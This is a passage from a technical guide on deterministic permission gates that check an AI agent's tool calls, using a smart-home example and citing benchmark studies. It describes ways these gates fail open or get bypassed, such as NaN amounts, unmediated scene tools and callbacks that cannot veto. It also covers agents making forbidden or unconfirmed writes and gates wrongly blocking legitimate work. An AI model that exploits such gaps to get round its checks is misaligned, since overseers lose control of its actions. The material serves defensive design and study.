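The gate takes four inputs and returns one of three decisions:

gate(call, identity, state, policy) → allow, deny or escalate

Identity covers the user and the session, state is what the program knows about the house, and policy is the set of rules. Escalating a call means holding it until a person decides. Bhattarai and Vu's version returns only allow or deny. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) adds escalation to a proposed standard for such gates, although the standard's reference code doesn't implement escalation yet. Uchibeke also requires the same inputs to always produce the same decision, which rules out using a language model inside the function.

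The program has to supply the requester's identity and the state itself. If `set_lock` had an argument called `requested_by`, the model would fill it with a likely value, and the gate would then check a guess. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) extends this requirement to the policy, so that no rule or list of permitted values may come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, even if a developer used a model to generate it before the system went live.

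### The checks in order

```
function gate(call, user, session, state, policy):
    try:
        tool = registry.find_exact(call.name)
        if tool is missing:
            return DENY("unknown tool")
        if tool not in policy.enabled_tools(user, session):
            return DENY("tool not enabled")
        if not fits_schema(call.arguments, tool.schema):
            return DENY("bad arguments")
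        for each (name, value) in call.arguments:
            if not policy.permits(user, tool, name, value):
                return DENY("value not permitted")
        if not policy.preconditions_hold(call, state):
            return DENY("wrong state")
        if state.uses_left(user, tool) < 1:
            return DENY("budget spent")
        if policy.needs_approval(call, user)
                and not state.has_approval(call):
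            return ESCALATE("confirmation needed")
        return ALLOW
    on any error:
        return DENY("gate error")

function handle(call, user, session):
    begin exclusive step
        state = read_current_state()
        decision = gate(call, user, session, state, policy)
        write_log(call, user, decision)
        if decision is ALLOW:
            spend_budget_and_approval(call, user)
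    end exclusive step
    if decision is ALLOW:
        result = run_tool(call)
        write_log(call, user, result)
```

The schema check tests a call against what the tool can accept from anyone, so it allows `front_door` and any whole number from 16 to 30. The value check depends on who is asking. It might let a guest control the hall lamp but not the living room lamp, or set the heating only between 18 and 22 degrees.

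Preconditions check the call against the current state. For example, a door must be closed before it locks. A budget limits how many times a call can run, such as five unlocks a day.

Some of the order is necessary. Code has to find the tool before it can apply a schema, and confirm that a value has the right type before it can check whether the value is acceptable. Approval comes last so that nobody has to confirm a call that the gate would refuse anyway. Uchibeke's algorithm also puts it last. If a resident confirms, the program should run `handle` again from the start, because the door may have opened or midnight may have passed in the meantime. The confirmation should count only for that exact call.

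The exclusive step prevents two calls from using the same permission. If one unlock remains and two requests arrive together, both could pass separate checks before either use is counted. The log entry comes before execution so that a full disk stops the call instead of letting it run unrecorded.

Designs differ on what happens to the budget when a tool fails. Agenra deducts one use before the tool runs and never restores it. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) instead reserves one use, returns it if it can verify that nothing happened, and keeps it on hold if the outcome is unknown. The second method suits a lock that often loses its connection, since residents could otherwise use up the day's unlocks on failed attempts. But it needs a reliable way to check whether the bolt moved.

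A refusal also has to include a reason that the rest of the program can act on. Local AI Suite's *ToolYard*, a small Python package for running calls that models write, returns every refusal as an ordinary result with a reason from a fixed list. It always runs its checks in the same order and reports the first failure. A retry loop can then send "bad arguments" back to the model with a note on which argument was wrong, but end the attempt on "tool not enabled". ToolYard's refusals never list the allowed tools, because the text goes back into the prompt.

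### When the gate itself breaks

When a gate crashes, loses its policy file or can't read a sensor, it either denies the call (fails closed) or lets it through (fails open). Under Uchibeke's standard, gates fail closed by default. Operators can choose to let them fail open during development or migration, and the log records that choice.

A check can also fail open by accident. An early version of ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's gate for agent tool calls, compared each payment with a maximum amount, and a test supplied NaN ("not a number") as the amount. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a rule of the form "deny if the amount is greater than the limit" didn't deny it. The corrected rule requires the amount to be a finite number between zero and the limit. Similarly, a rule that denies locking when the door is "open" will allow it when the sensor reports "unknown",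 so the rule should require "closed".

A gate that fails closed blocks protective actions as well as risky ones. If it crashes at bedtime, nobody can lock or unlock the door by voice. Residents still have keys and wall switches, so this is usually an inconvenience. Where it is more serious, the developer can write a small fallback policy that depends on none of the broken parts and permits only a few protective actions, such as locking a closed door.

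### The three requests at the gate

A resident makes the three requests from a known phone at nine in the evening. The model answers the television request with a call that switches off the lamp.

| Check | "Dim the living room lamp" | "Turn off the TV" | "Unlock the front door" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed call | `set_light`, living room lamp, 40 | `set_light`, living room lamp, 0 | `set_lock`, front door, unlocked |
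| Known tool | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Enabled for this user | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Schema | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Permitted values | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Preconditions | Pass | Pass | Pass, because it is before midnight |
| Budget | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Approval | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Decision | Allow | Allow | Escalate |

From a guest's phone, the unlock call would fail the second check. After midnight it would fail the fifth, even for a resident.

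The gate doesn't stop the wrong lamp call because the resident is allowed to switch off that lamp, and the gate checks only that permission, not what the resident said. In the study by Kasnesis and colleagues, most of the calls that models made for impossible requests named real devices. A gate that checked only permissions would have allowed every such call that the user was entitled to make.

### Comparing the call with the user's words

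To catch a substitution, code has to compare the device in the call with the request. In the simplest method, the developer lists the names people use for each connected device, such as "living room lamp", "lamp" and "light". A second list holds common household things that the system doesn't control, such as "TV" and "television". The gate searches the transcript for these words before it allows the call.

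A lenient comparison stops the call only if the transcript mentions something other than the device in the call. A strict comparison also requires the transcript to name that device and no other. In the examples below, the gate asks the resident whenever the comparison fails.

| Request | Proposed call | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn off the TV" | Living room lamp off | Asks | Asks |
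| "Turn off the telly" ("telly" is on neither list) | Living room lamp off | Allows the wrong call | Asks |
| "It's too dark in here" | Living room lamp to 100 | Allows | Asks needlessly |
| "Turn off the lamp next to the TV" | Living room lamp off | Asks needlessly | Asks needlessly |
| "Leave the living room lamp on" | Living room lamp off | Allows the wrong call | Allows the wrong call |

Both versions are deterministic because the same transcript and call always give the same result. But they only match words. They don't check which object a verb applies to, and if the speech recogniser gets the device's name wrong, they compare the call with the wrong word. A developer could use the strict version for locks and the lenient one for lamps. Then if a user said "unlock the garage" and the model proposed unlocking the front door, the system would ask the user before running the call. A request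 like "it's too dark in here" could still turn on a lamp.

*Trail*, the local smart-home system by Masood and colleagues, matches words in the request before the model chooses. If a resident says "call the hallway light the front light", code stores that name. When a later request contains the name, code selects the device, and the model chooses only what to do with it.

When no stored name matches, Trail uses a model to score the rooms, then the devices in the chosen room, then the operations. Each list includes the option "none". Code multiplies the probabilities of the three choices and refuses the request if the product is below a threshold. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 give a product of about 0.49. Trail got six of the seven requests from the earlier Qwen2.5 test right, including the ambiguous "turn off the light", which it refused. Its one mistake was to set the heating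 to 26°C for "a bit warmer". The threshold check is deterministic, but it will still allow a call for the wrong lamp if the model's probabilities are high enough.

ToolFence also uses a model to interpret the request, but does so before the agent acts. A separate language model reads only the user's request and the trusted tool definitions, then writes a list of permissions. Each permission names a tool, sets how often the agent may use it and gives a rule for every argument. The rule may require the value to match the request exactly, require it to come from a particular field in an earlier tool's output, or leave it to the agent. For example, a request to pay $100 to BillPay becomes permission for one payment of exactly $100 to BillPay.

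A deterministic monitor then checks each proposed call against the permissions, the argument rules and the remaining uses. If it finds no permission for a step, a second isolated model can review the step and add the permission. The monitor contains no model, but it enforces rules that a model wrote, which violates Mellafe Zuvic's requirement that policy never come from model output. If the first model decided that "the TV" meant the living room lamp, the monitor would enforce that mistake. Two separate readings give the system two chances to notice that there is no television, but the benefit is probably smaller when the same small model does both, because it may make the same mistake twice.

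Hand-written rules work better when the request has to contain one specific thing. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for a simulated airline's booking agent, including one that blocks a booking with checked bags unless the customer asked for them. The monitor enforcing the rules blocked 22 calls that added bags nobody had requested. However, the airline rule for confirmations accepts a "yes" from anywhere in the customer's earlier messages, so agreement about one reservation can count for another. In a house, the same flaw would let a "yes" about a lamp count as confirmation to unlock a door.

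### The Command Gate theorem

Bhattarai and Vu state the gate's guarantee as a theorem. If the authorisation function is deterministic, contains no language model and mediates every action, then no sequence of model outputs can cause the system to execute an action that isn't on the fixed list or that the function denies.

The proof is short:

1. Suppose an action runs.
2. Every action goes through the gate, so the gate must have examined this one.
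3. The gate releases an action only if it is on the list and the function returns "allow".
4. The action was therefore on the list, and the function didn't deny it.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of a gate. The argument assumes nothing about the model, so it holds for a large hosted model and for one quantized to 2 bits that outputs nonsense. A developer can replace or retrain the model without redoing the proof. The hard part is making sure that a real system meets the theorem's conditions.

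Complete mediation can fail when a tool does more than its registry entry declares. Suppose someone adds a `run_scene` tool, and the scene "guests arriving" turns on the lamps and unlocks the front door. The gate permits the call to `run_scene` but never receives a call to `set_lock`. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues found this problem with a batch tool that performed more deletions than its registration declared, and their monitor allowed a deletion that nobody had listed. To prevent this, `run_scene` has to send each action in the scene back through the gate.

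The gate also needs accurate facts. If the house computer's clock is set to the wrong time zone, a rule against unlocking after midnight will apply at the wrong hours. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee depends on both complete mediation and "faithful observation", meaning that the facts given to the policy correctly describe what happened. Their monitor covers only the routes its developers have instrumented, so it wouldn't detect a program that opened its own network connection.

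The theorem also takes the policy as given, so it still holds when a policy that lets residents control every lamp allows the wrong lamp call. Bhattarai and Vu therefore describe it as a guarantee about authorisation, not about the model's behaviour. The objection they take most seriously is that gates are too hard to design, because no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe. They reply that a gate only has to enforce rules that people have written, and that those rules may sometimes block legitimate actions. This reply is convincing for a house with four tools but weaker for an assistant that can run any shell command, because nobody can list in advance what such a command might do.

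### What common frameworks check by default

Many developers run tool calls through an agent framework, a library that passes text between the model and the tools, instead of writing that code themselves. In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three let a developer limit which tools the model can use, but none blocked calls by default because of their argument values.

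LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex look up the tool's name in a table, may check that the arguments have the right form, and then run the tool with the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the permitted actions and limit what the access key can do. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

Mellafe Zuvic tested a call that would change a merchant's payout account to one that wasn't on the approved list. LangChain's default code ran the call against a simulated payment system, while ScopeGate denied it.

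In the example house, such a framework would provide the first check in the pseudocode and usually the third. It would provide the second only if the developer registered different tools for guests and residents. A guest could unlock the door through any assistant that had `set_lock`, because the lock would receive only the assistant's credentials. Security researchers call such an assistant a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

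The audit covers three products at particular versions, and its author also wrote the gate it recommends. The audit didn't examine any checks that Stripe may run on its own servers. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call the results security flaws, because these frameworks leave authorisation to the developer. The risk is that a developer may assume the framework handles authorisation.

Adding a gate may take more than attaching a function to a framework's hooks. Uchibeke lists LangChain's `on_tool_start` callback as a place where calls can be blocked, but Mellafe Zuvic found that a callback's return value can't veto a call. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues warn that a callback must pass on a rejection in a way that stops the tool. A developer can test a particular version by installing a gate that denies every call and checking whether any tool still runs.

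### Predicates, policy languages and proofs

The simplest way to write the policy is as predicates, functions in ordinary code that return true or false. The house needs perhaps a dozen, and its developer can test all 1,760 cases after every change. This gets harder as the rules multiply. If each tool's code contains its own rules about guests, nobody can easily list everything a guest may do.

A policy language keeps the rules in one place, separate from the program. Two widely used policy languages are Amazon's Cedar and Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent project. According to Palumbo and colleagues, such systems mainly base decisions on the user's identity and group memberships and the resource's attributes. That suits rules such as "guests may control lamps in shared rooms". Cedar also has a formally verified procedure for evaluating its policies.

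Palumbo and colleagues use Datalog, a logic language that researchers first developed for querying databases. Their system is called FORGE, but it has no connection with Zambelli's Forge. In Datalog, part of the house policy could look like this:

```
Allow(c) :- SetsLight(c), FromResident(c).
Allow(c) :- Unlocks(c), FromResident(c), Confirmed(c).
Deny(c)  :- Unlocks(c), AfterMidnight(c).
```

The first line means that call c is allowed if it sets a light and came from a resident. When a resident confirms an unlock at half past midnight, the second and third rules both apply. Denials override permissions, so the door stays locked whatever order the rules are in. If no rule applies, the system uses a default decision, which should be to deny.

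Datalog suits rules about the events that led to a call. One policy blocks a coding agent from publishing code until security scans have passed on every recent edit. Scans from before the edit don't count. The monitor records which events depended on which, and Datalog can follow chains of these dependencies to any length. Evaluation always finishes because the set of facts is finite. The monitor took a median of 0.19 milliseconds per decision when 32 agents ran at once. Uchibeke's gate took a median of 53 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the seconds that many local models need to write a call.

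A gate written in a policy language isn't necessarily deterministic. Palumbo and colleagues allow rules to call outside functions, and one of their rules asks a language model whether a message reveals private reasons for a person's absence. They acknowledge that this check can miss things. They also let a language model translate written instructions into Datalog, but recommend checking before deployment that every instruction has a rule and every rule is based on an instruction.

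Agenra goes further and proves properties of the gate's own code. Its core is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The proofs cover, among other things, how the core matches permissions and counts their uses. They also address how making a permission broader can break something that used to work, a problem that is easy to miss in testing.

Suppose a cleaner has two permissions, the first to unlock the back door once and the second to unlock the front door once. The gate uses the first permission that fits. The owner then widens the first permission to cover either door. If the cleaner starts with the front door, the gate uses up the widened permission. Only the front-door permission is left, so the cleaner can no longer unlock the back door. The change also lets the cleaner unlock the front door twice.

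Agenra can certify that a new policy still permits every sequence of calls that worked under the old one. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tested this on 51 policy changes they had written. Agenra certified all 21 changes that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit from one unlock to two preserves every old sequence but also allows a second unlock that the owner may not want.

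The proofs don't cover the Python code that translates the policy and runs the tools, and they assume that each tool does only what its declaration lists. They also can't detect a missing rule. The researchers' own example policy, for sending a summary of a private report, originally didn't require the message to come from the step that removes private fields, so the verified core accepted other public text until they added that rule.

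| Approach | Best suited to | What still has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain predicates | A few tools and rules | The code and its tests |
| Cedar or Rego | Many users, groups and devices | The policy and the facts supplied to it |
| Datalog with a record of events | Rules about what led to a call | The policy and a complete record |
| Agenra | Limited-use permissions that change often | The policy, the tool declarations and the surrounding Python |

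For the example house, plain predicates are enough. A policy language becomes worthwhile when the rules change more often than the program, or when someone other than the developer has to read them. A verified core makes most sense where permissions get used up and an error in counting them would be serious, as with payments.

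## What gates prevent and what they let through

By design, a gate stops every call that its rules forbid, as long as all calls pass through it and the facts it checks are correct. Experiments can show how often models propose forbidden calls, what happens to the task after a refusal, and how often the rules are wrong.

### Forbidden calls that run without an error

τ²-bench is a benchmark in which one model handles customer-service requests while another plays the customer. The agent's prompt contains the company's policy, and a run succeeds if the company's database ends up in the right state. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates on its 50 airline tasks.

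Many of the airline's tools are policy-permissive, which means they execute any well-formed call, even one the rules forbid. For example, the cancellation tool checks that a reservation exists and then cancels it, whatever the fare conditions. A self-enforcing tool checks its own preconditions and returns an error when they fail, like a smart lock that does not extend its bolt while the door is open.

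With no gates, OpenAI's inexpensive gpt-4o-mini failed about 70% of its runs. In 78% of those failures, the database was wrong but no tool had returned an error, so neither the agent nor an operator would have noticed. Some of these runs may not have broken any rule, since an agent can also leave the database wrong by not making a change the customer wanted.

Reddy and colleagues then added four gates, written as short Python functions. Before each write, the gates read the database and the proposed call and either allow the call or return a reason for refusing it. They enforce the rules on cancellations, baggage and passenger numbers, and stop the agent from changing a record it hasn't read.

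| Agent | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gain for gpt-4o-mini was 12.4 points, with a 95% interval from 4.0 to 21.2, and it was almost the same with new seeds. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five attempts on 26% of tasks with gates, compared with 8% without them. The evidence for gpt-5.2 is weaker, because Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test and the interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

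The runs with new seeds used the same 50 tasks, so they don't test how the gates would do on unfamiliar ones. The gain depends heavily on the choice of tasks. It was 30 points on eight tasks that Reddy and colleagues had picked for this kind of failure.

### When a refusal helps

Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something. On those tasks, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

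In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. Agents with gates passed this task in all 16 attempts, and agents without them passed at most one in 16. The lie didn't affect the gate because it looked up the reservation and didn't use the conversation as input. In the example house, a guest who claims that a resident has already approved an unlock would fail to get it for the same reason.

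A refusal doesn't always lead to a better plan. In another task, gpt-4o-mini kept running into the same gate and failed all five attempts.

Reddy and colleagues also tried gates where they expected no benefit. The benchmark's retail tools already enforce many of their own preconditions, and adding gates on eight retail tasks lowered successes from 40 to 37 out of 64. The drop could be chance, though a bug in one gate also blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. On 200 multi-turn items from BFCL, a gate that checked calls against the function schemas was never triggered.

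However, a tool can enforce some rules and not others. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate built for the same retail tools and tested with Gemma 4 26B at four bits per weight. With the gate, the share of the agent's writes that broke the policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Most of the blocked calls were changes that the customer hadn't confirmed, and the retail tools don't check for confirmation. Overall task success fell slightly, from 52.4% to 50.2%, but the share of runs that succeeded without breaking a rule rose from 41.0% to 47.8%.

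Likewise, the smart lock that checks for an open door may still unlock for anyone who can reach the assistant, so the gate has to enforce the rule about who may unlock it.

### How often the gates were right

Reddy and colleagues counted a blocked call as correctly blocked if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided it. They audited the four gates and a fifth they had considered, for basic-economy fares. The last column shows the change in success, in percentage points, when they removed that gate and kept the other four.

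| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Precision | Success without this gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic-economy fares | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The baggage gate is as deterministic as the cancellation gate, but 40 of its 42 blocks stopped a call that the task needed.

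Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all the improvement. The audit is stronger evidence for the gate's precision than for its share of the improvement, because removing the gate lowered success by only two points. Removing the passenger-count gate, which had made no mistakes, raised success by four points, so differences of this size may be mostly noise.

These gates fail open, so a call goes ahead if the code checking it crashes. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that faulty gate code wouldn't block legitimate calls, which is sensible in an experiment on simulated bookings. But it weakens the guarantee, because forbidden writes can get through the same way. Failing open also doesn't help when a gate runs normally but returns the wrong result, as the baggage gate did.

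A gate that fails closed, denying any call it can't evaluate, can also block calls needlessly. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested such a gate. Of the 1,702 calls it stopped, 72 had run into a fault in the surrounding software, which mishandled the precision of prices. Failing open or closed is tolerable when a call controls a lamp, but when it unlocks a door, 72 needless refusals are easier to accept than one unchecked unlock.

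### Small models behind a gate

Neither gpt-4o-mini nor gpt-5.2 is a small local model. A gate would block the same calls from a small model, because its guarantee doesn't depend on which model proposes them. But a small model may not show the same 12-point gain, which depends on how often the model proposes forbidden writes and whether it can find another way after a refusal.

Smaller models don't necessarily break more rules than larger ones. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) reports that an airline gate raised the success rate of a 235-billion-parameter model from 39% to 54%, but made no difference to a 35-billion-parameter model that rarely violated the policy.

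Sankar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on small models. They ran five Qwen models on 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks, first without a gate, then with one that only said the call hadn't run, and finally with one that also named the broken rule and gave a hint. These are the shares of tasks each model completed:

| Model | No gate | Refusal only | Refusal with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
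| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All five | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

No forbidden call ran with the gate in place, but without it at least 33 ran and changed the database, in 28 of the 1,390 runs. The true number of forbidden calls may be higher, because Sankar and colleagues couldn't check afterwards whether the customer had consented to each change.

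Average success didn't rise for these models as it had for gpt-4o-mini, because they made fewer damaging writes for the gate to prevent and the gate itself did some harm. When the gate gave only a refusal, success fell by 3.8 points, which was statistically significant. When it also gave reasons, the drop was 1.8 points, which could be chance. Success fell most on retail tasks, from 73.9% to 66.0% even with reasons. That may be partly because the gate allowed only one modification per order, a stricter rule than the benchmark's own.

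Giving reasons for denials also reduced repeated attempts. Qwen3.5 2B tried each denied action about 1.9 times without an explanation and 1.4 times with one. But the smallest model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, hardly benefited. The gate denied 276 of its actions with a reason, and the model later met the missing requirement and completed only five of them. Some of the others should never have run, but a developer can't count on a model of that size to work out what to do next.

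Many of the stopped calls could be caught with a simple check. Nearly a third were invalid, mostly because the agent had called tools on the customer's phone that weren't in the agent's registry. Another 338 were writes that the customer hadn't confirmed.

### Safe but unfinished

A gate guarantees only that forbidden calls don't run. It can also make a task more likely to succeed, as it did for gpt-4o-mini, but a permitted call can still be the wrong one.

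Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *PEN-STACK*, found a wide gap between safety and completion in a small local model. Their software helps plan where and how to insert genes into a genome, and it accepts a number as a result only if one of its validated tools produced it. They gave Qwen2.5 1.5B and two larger models 40 planning goals, each requiring six numbers that a model can't work out by itself.

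Without tools, the small model invented 97.1% of the numbers. A prompt telling it not to invent any reduced that to 5 out of 240. With the tools, neither the small model nor the larger ones invented any.

But the small model used tool calls to address only 27% of the required fields, compared with 81% and 84% for the larger models. Those figures include fields for which a tool correctly returned that the value was unknown. The tools could supply at most four of the six numbers. The larger models obtained all four for 30 and 34 of the 40 goals, while the small model did so for only one. The small model called at least one tool for 38 of the goals, so it usually started the work but left most of it unfinished.

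Ali and colleagues also point out that a number traced to a tool can still be wrong. Similarly, checking replies against the record of executed calls would catch the 2-bit Polish model's invented reports, but it would miss a jammed lock that returns a success status.

A gate can refuse an action, but it can't make the model take one. If the model omits the call to lock the front door during the night routine, the gate has nothing to examine. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving out a necessary call was the most common failure for each of the six large models it tested.

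They tried to fix this with three checks before each tool call. One looks for bad arguments, another for a required tool the agent has skipped, and the third for irrelevant or repeated calls. If a check fails, the agent gets an explanation and can revise its plan twice before the program alerts a person. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the checks turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes and wrongly blocked 2 of the 429 that had succeeded.

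However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 performs all three checks, so they aren't deterministic gates. They make success more likely but aren't guaranteed to catch any particular error. The same model also graded the results. Naik and colleagues report only the checks' combined effect, so we don't know how much the argument check or the coverage check contributes. To copy the method, a household running a small model would also need a second, much stronger model. For a routine with known steps, code that controls the sequence can make sure the lock call happens.

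### Missing rules

A gate enforces only the rules that somebody has written. In the retail test by Yu and colleagues, 40 calls that broke the policy got past the gate. The gate had no rule for 21 of them. The policy restricts where a refund can go and forbids exchanging an item for itself, but the gate checked neither. Another 14 calls broke the requirement for customer confirmation. The gate had a rule for this, but nearly all of the 14 used the tool that changes a customer's address, and the gate didn't apply the rule to that tool.

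Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate checker, whose hand-written rules at first didn't fully cover refunds and exchanges either. After an audit found this, they added the missing rules to the checker, and the measured violation rate with the gate in place rose from 3.3% to 6.9%.

People can find and fix missing rules. Yu and colleagues traced 39 of the 40 calls to a specific gap, and a rule that fills a gap applies to every later call, whichever model is running. Denying by default also helps, but only with tools that nobody has permitted. If the policy permits residents to use `set_lock` and its author forgets the midnight rule, the door will open at one in the morning. The example house has only 1,760 cases, so the owner can print every combination the gate allows and look for ones that seem wrong.

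### Stale or false facts

A gate can apply the right rule to an outdated fact. For example, a resident confirms a call to lock the front door, somebody then opens the door, and the program still sends the command because it uses the earlier sensor reading.

Sankar and colleagues give each snapshot of the database a revision, a short code computed from the data that the decision depends on. A confirmation is valid only for one exact call at one revision. If that data changes, the code no longer matches and the customer has to confirm again.

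This catches changes that the software knows about, but not a sensor stuck on "closed" or a wrong assumption. In *Securing quantum error correction against misleading advice from AI agents*, Özgüler (2026) used simulations of error correction in quantum computers to test a gate on updates from a Qwen3 8B adviser. The gate let through no harmful updates while its assumptions about changing conditions held, but let through harmful ones in 8 of 12 cases when they didn't.

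Where possible, the device itself should make the final check. A lock that reads its own door sensor as it moves the bolt is less likely to rely on an outdated reading than a gate on a computer in another room.

### False blocks

The baggage gate's bad rule stopped a lot of legitimate work, and rules that look right can do the same. Under the airline's policy, customers can't modify basic-economy flights but can change cabin. Yu and colleagues' gate blocked every use of the flight-update tool on basic-economy reservations, including permitted cabin upgrades.

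Developers can look for such errors by running the rules over recorded calls before deploying the gate. Yu and colleagues did this with a telecom rule meant to allow payment requests only for overdue bills. The rule was backwards and would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The replay didn't flag the cabin error because it reported only rules that blocked at least 90% of a tool's calls. A household could log the gate's decisions for a week while letting it block only unlocks, then read through the refusals.

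Rules are more likely to cause false blocks when they depend on interpretation. In another benchmark used by Zhang and colleagues, the agent had to recognise from ordinary text when a task was due. When the gate enforced a model's judgement of this, the 35-billion-parameter agent did worse than with no gate. A sensor reading that the door is closed is a good basis for denying an action, but it is better to ask the resident when the only reason to block a request is that they probably didn't mean it.

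### The cost of upkeep

Someone has to revise the rules whenever the tools or the policy change. Reddy and colleagues add that gates need a new audit for each model, because gates chosen for one model can obstruct another. With gpt-5.2, three tasks got worse after a gate blocked something.

Yu and colleagues reduce the work by having a language model draft the rules from the written policy. Their airline gate needed 40 calls to a local 26-billion-parameter model, and task success with the resulting ten rules wasn't significantly worse than with 16 hand-written ones. But 37% of the drafts had structural faults. In retail, one draft required customers to identify themselves before the agent used any tool, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have started. Ordinary code found this kind of fault by comparing each rule with the list of tools.

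This approach conflicts with Mellafe Zuvic's requirement that no policy come from a model's output. Sankar and colleagues also used a model to draft their rules, but people reviewed and corrected them before the experiment. Their three policies contain 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean, a manageable amount to read.

Changing the model doesn't require new rules, but adding a device does. Yu and colleagues reused their ten airline rules with Llama 3.3 70B, and the share of its writes that broke the policy fell from 86.9% to 7.1%, though only 28 writes got through in 250 runs. If the example house gets a garage door and the gate denies by default, nobody can open the door by voice until someone has written rules for it.

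## Limiting the damage of a call that is permitted but wrong

Suppose the example house gets a second smart lock, on the back door. A visitor rings at the front, a resident says "let Anna in", and the model proposes unlocking the back door. The resident is allowed to open either door, so the gate treats this call the same way as the correct one. Comparing the call with the transcript doesn't reveal the error, because the resident didn't name a door. No permission rule can catch this substitution error, so the developer has to limit the damage it can do.

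### Sorting calls by consequence

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes by what it would take to put things right afterwards. The last column applies these classes to the house.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because nothing changed | Run | `list_devices` |
| R1 | Restoring a recorded state | Run, then notify | Dimming a lamp |
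| R2 | A further action at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Heating an empty house |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Unlocking a door |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Never run autonomously | Erasing the lock's only access log |

In a home, the simplest way to handle R4 actions is to leave their tools out of the registry. Erasing an access log, for example, does not need to be possible by voice.

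Each call gets its own class, because one tool can do things with very different consequences. *L3M* (2026), which describes a control program for agents, assigns each tool the tier of its least recoverable effect. Under that rule, `set_lock` would need confirmation even to lock a door. Waghmare and Sufi start from the same cautious class but let a rule lower it for a narrowly defined form of the call, such as one whose state is "locked". If the argument is missing or unfamiliar, the call keeps the higher class. An unclassified tool counts as R4.

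The scheme places all changes to physical state in class R3, so taken literally it would require confirmation before dimming a lamp. A developer can lower the class for a particular installation by recording a reason, and lamps are an obvious candidate.

Classifying tools takes judgement. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, only 75 of the ratings matched the draft registry, and 67 were higher. Tool developers can also supply hints that a tool only reads, that its changes are destructive, or that repeating it is safe (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A program should assume the worst when hints are missing, and it shouldn't trust hints from an unknown server. The hints also can't express R2. For 118 of 481 tools, Waghmare and Sufi found that the hints implied a different class than their own registry did.

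### Running with undo

A tool has to prepare for an undo before it acts. In *CoAgent* (2026), every tool that changes something has three parts. The first saves whatever the reversal will need, the second makes the change, and the third restores the old state. To dim a lamp from 70% to 40%, the program saves the 70% setting, dims the lamp, and restores it to 70% if a resident says "undo".

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for a true restoration. The program must have a full record of the earlier state, the user must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. If the program can't save the old state, the call goes back to its higher class.

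Undoing a call can erase later changes even when all three conditions hold. In tests on text files, Waghmare and Sufi had someone else edit a file after the agent did. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit every time. Restoring it only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit kept the later work, but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. In the house, a resident might turn the lamp down to 20% by hand after the assistant sets it to 40%. The undo should run only if the lamp is still at 40%.

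Relocking the back door doesn't remove anyone who came in while it was unlocked. *Task-State Governance* (2026) recommends clearly marking such steps as irreversible, so that the interface never offers an undo that won't work. Instead, the system could delay the action briefly, announce "Unlocking the back door in five seconds" and let the resident cancel. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) also lists cancellation, where the tool supports it, among its measures against irreversible side effects.

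### Limits, dry runs and interlocks

A limit on values reduces the damage from a wrong argument. The thermostat's schema allows a sudden jump of five degrees, but few people want one. When Trail set the heating to 26°C for "a bit warmer" in a room at 21°C, a limit of two degrees per command would have blocked the change. The program should then ask the resident instead of silently choosing 23°C, because the resident may have wanted a large change.

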